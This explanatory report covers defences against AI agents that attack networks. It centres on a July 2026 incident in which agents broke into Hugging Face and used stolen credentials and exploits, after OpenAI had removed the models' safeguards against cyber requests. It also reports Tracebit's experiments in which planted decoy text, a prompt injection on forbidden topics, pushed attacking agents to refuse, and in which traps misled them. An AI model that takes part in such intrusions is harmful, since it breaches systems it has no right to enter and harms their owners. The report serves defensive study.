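Faster patching would have done little for Hugging Face, because its staff didn't know about the flaws the agents exploited there. In the wider incident, it could have blocked only the published Linux exploit that agents used on one of OpenAI's machines on 19 July. But patching is still essential against the many attackers who rely on known flaws. Companies have to decide which patches to install first. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* describes a WordPress attack that let an anonymous visitor run commands on a standard installation. A researcher found it in a weekend by giving AI agents the source code. WordPress's release notes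 rated the main flaw as high severity, a separate advisory rated it as critical, and its numerical score didn't reflect the whole attack. A company that relied on one rating might have patched it too late. TrustedSec recommends also asking whether a stranger can reach the flaw, whether it affects ordinary installations and what an attacker would gain.

The last measure, continuous testing, is meant to catch flaws that appear as a system changes. OpenAI points out that several apparently unrelated changes can combine to open a gap in a system that was secure the week before. A yearly penetration test could miss such a gap for months, while an agent could test for it every night. The agents ARTEMIS and XBOW have found many real flaws in live systems, but ARTEMIS missed some that people found, so a clean result from a testing agent wouldn't prove that a network was secure.

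### Decoys against attacking agents

Decoys have more direct experimental support than most of these measures. A decoy credential, or canary, looks like a real password or key, but no legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to use it is strong evidence of an intruder. Staff can safely give the resulting alert the highest priority, which addresses the problem Hugging Face had with its alert. In July the agents routinely checked whether stolen credentials worked, so they would probably have tried a decoy.

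Cox quotes a talk at the Black Hat security conference in which OpenAI recommended decoys, partly because an attacker who suspects a trap has to slow down. Cox works for Tracebit, which sells decoys, and lists eleven points in the July incident where its products might have raised an alert. The list is hypothetical, but Tracebit has also run experiments.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) tested five models in an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Each agent started with a low-level account and instructions to do as much as it could without destroying anything. In some runs, Tracebit added one decoy secret containing text about a forbidden subject to make the model refuse to continue. Text about dangerous biology worked best on Western models, while text about Chinese political topics worked best on Chinese models.

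Across 152 runs, the decoy reduced the share of agents that gained full administrator rights from 57% to 5%. The share that completed any attack path fell from 91% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator rights in 93% of runs without the decoy and in none with it. Every agent that completed an attack path in an account with the decoy also set off the decoy's alarm.

Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) comments that the method "seems to work". But the method depends on safeguards that a determined attacker may be able to remove. Tracebit used the Chinese models through Chinese providers, which have filters of their own. An attacker who ran an open-weight model privately would avoid those filters and could retrain the model to refuse less. Tracebit hadn't tested models altered in this way, and it couldn't test OpenAI's models or Anthropic's strongest ones. It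 acknowledges that attackers may adapt.

It's unclear whether the text would have stopped the agents at Hugging Face. OpenAI had removed the safeguards against cyber requests, but its report doesn't specify whether the models would still have refused requests about biology.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 773 runs across seven models and nine kinds of trap. The traps included encrypted material that took a long time to crack and a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Tracebit excluded runs in which a model refused or a provider blocked it, and placed ordinary decoys in the comparison runs too. The results therefore depend less on refusal and mostly show how well the traps misled or delayed agents that kept going.

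Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without the traps and in 13 of 70 runs with all nine traps. Those 13 successes were very unevenly distributed.

| Models | Successful runs with all nine traps |
|---|---|
| Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber | 0 of 40 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Opus | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. But the result is consistent with Tracebit's observation that more capable models are harder to deceive. The 19% average for all models would therefore be a poor guide to an attack by the best one. Tracebit also expects published research like this to end up in models' training data, which could make these traps less effective.

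The traps did slow Astra down. Its average run took 81 minutes instead of 9, and it completed 1.1 objectives per run instead of 2.4. For six models with complete records, the cost of each objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10, but $31 would deter few criminals. The delay is more useful to defenders. Five minutes into the runs, 41 of the 71 agents without traps had reached an objective, compared with none of the 70 that faced all nine traps. A company benefits only if a person or an automated system responds in the extra time, and at Hugging Face the alert didn't wake the on-call team.

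Some traps were effective on their own. With only the fake report, Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber together succeeded in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. With the encrypted material, GLM 5.3 took 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of 4, but it still reached an objective in all ten runs. A company using fake reports would have to make sure that its own staff and defensive agents didn't believe them.

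A company that sells decoys produced nearly all these figures, using networks it built itself. Academic researchers had already proposed similar methods. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes ways to hide real assets, plant lures and trap agents in loops by exploiting weaknesses such as limited memory. Decoys also need maintenance. Tracebit concedes that AI can quickly pick out old ones that don't match the network around them or that nobody has used for months.

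### What else has faced an AI attacker

Some experimental evidence also supports using active defenders. In the Dynamic Cyber Ranges tests, attacking agents succeeded much less often when AI defenders were present. Those defenders could respond during the attack, not just correlate alerts and wait for a person. But automatic responses are risky, because an agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's database may do more harm than an intruder.

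Standard memory protections, a much older kind of defence, stopped most of Claude Mythos Preview's exploits in ExploitGym without having to detect or respond to the model.

Evidence on automated repair is less encouraging, since some of the patches that the same model wrote for Cloudflare broke other code.

The evidence for short-lived credentials, segmentation and outbound limits is less direct. Elastic and OpenAI recommend them based on the July incident and long experience with human attackers, but neither reports an experiment in which an AI agent attacked the same network with and without them. That is no reason to delay using them, but readers can't tell from these accounts how much each one would reduce an agent's chance of success, or which one a company with a small budget should buy first.

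### Whether the basics are enough

Governments had recommended much the same measures almost three weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), published on 22 June, the heads of cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months.

The Five Eyes agencies asked organisations to reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach, install patches faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls, and rehearse for breaches. They said these actions are "not new, but are now urgent". They also urged defenders to use AI to find flaws and monitor unusual behaviour. Their statement is addressed to executives, so it doesn't specify how fast a company should patch or which measure to start with.

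TrustedSec, a security company, makes the best case for such basic controls, arguing that a model can't reason its way past a control that is actually enforced. Even a more intelligent attacker can't reach a machine if the network has no route to it. If logging in requires a physical security key, even a well-written phishing message can't make the key release its credential to a fake site. The July incident offers some support, since a list of permitted addresses blocked the agents' first attempts to get secrets from the worker.

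Evron disagrees, writing that classic security basics and permissions "won't be effective against an agent". *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, makes the milder claim that basic security hygiene alone can't stop autonomous agents. Evron's claim seems too strong, because the same list of addresses would have blocked those requests whoever sent them. But the agents then found another way in, which supports the milder claim.

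TrustedSec accepts much of this. It observes that almost no organisation has a single, consistently enforced barrier. Most have years of exceptions, old systems and unfinished projects, and AI makes it easy to search for gaps between controls.

Suppose a company applies a control correctly on 297 of its 300 machines, or 99%. A human attacker with time to check 20 machines at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the three gaps, while an agent that can check all 300 will find every gap. The control therefore protects the company much less against the agent, even though it works equally well against both attackers wherever it applies.

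OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls for each purpose. If the company in the example added a second control, also missing from three machines at random, the chance that any machine lacked both would be only about 3%. In practice, the same machines tend to lack both. An old machine that can't run the latest protective software may also be the one that staff are afraid to patch, and a manager who grants it one exemption may well grant another.

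Buying more security products doesn't necessarily solve this. TrustedSec suggests that companies review the serious attacks they have detected or prevented and record which control was responsible each time. If the same control was nearly always responsible, the company may depend on it more than it realises.
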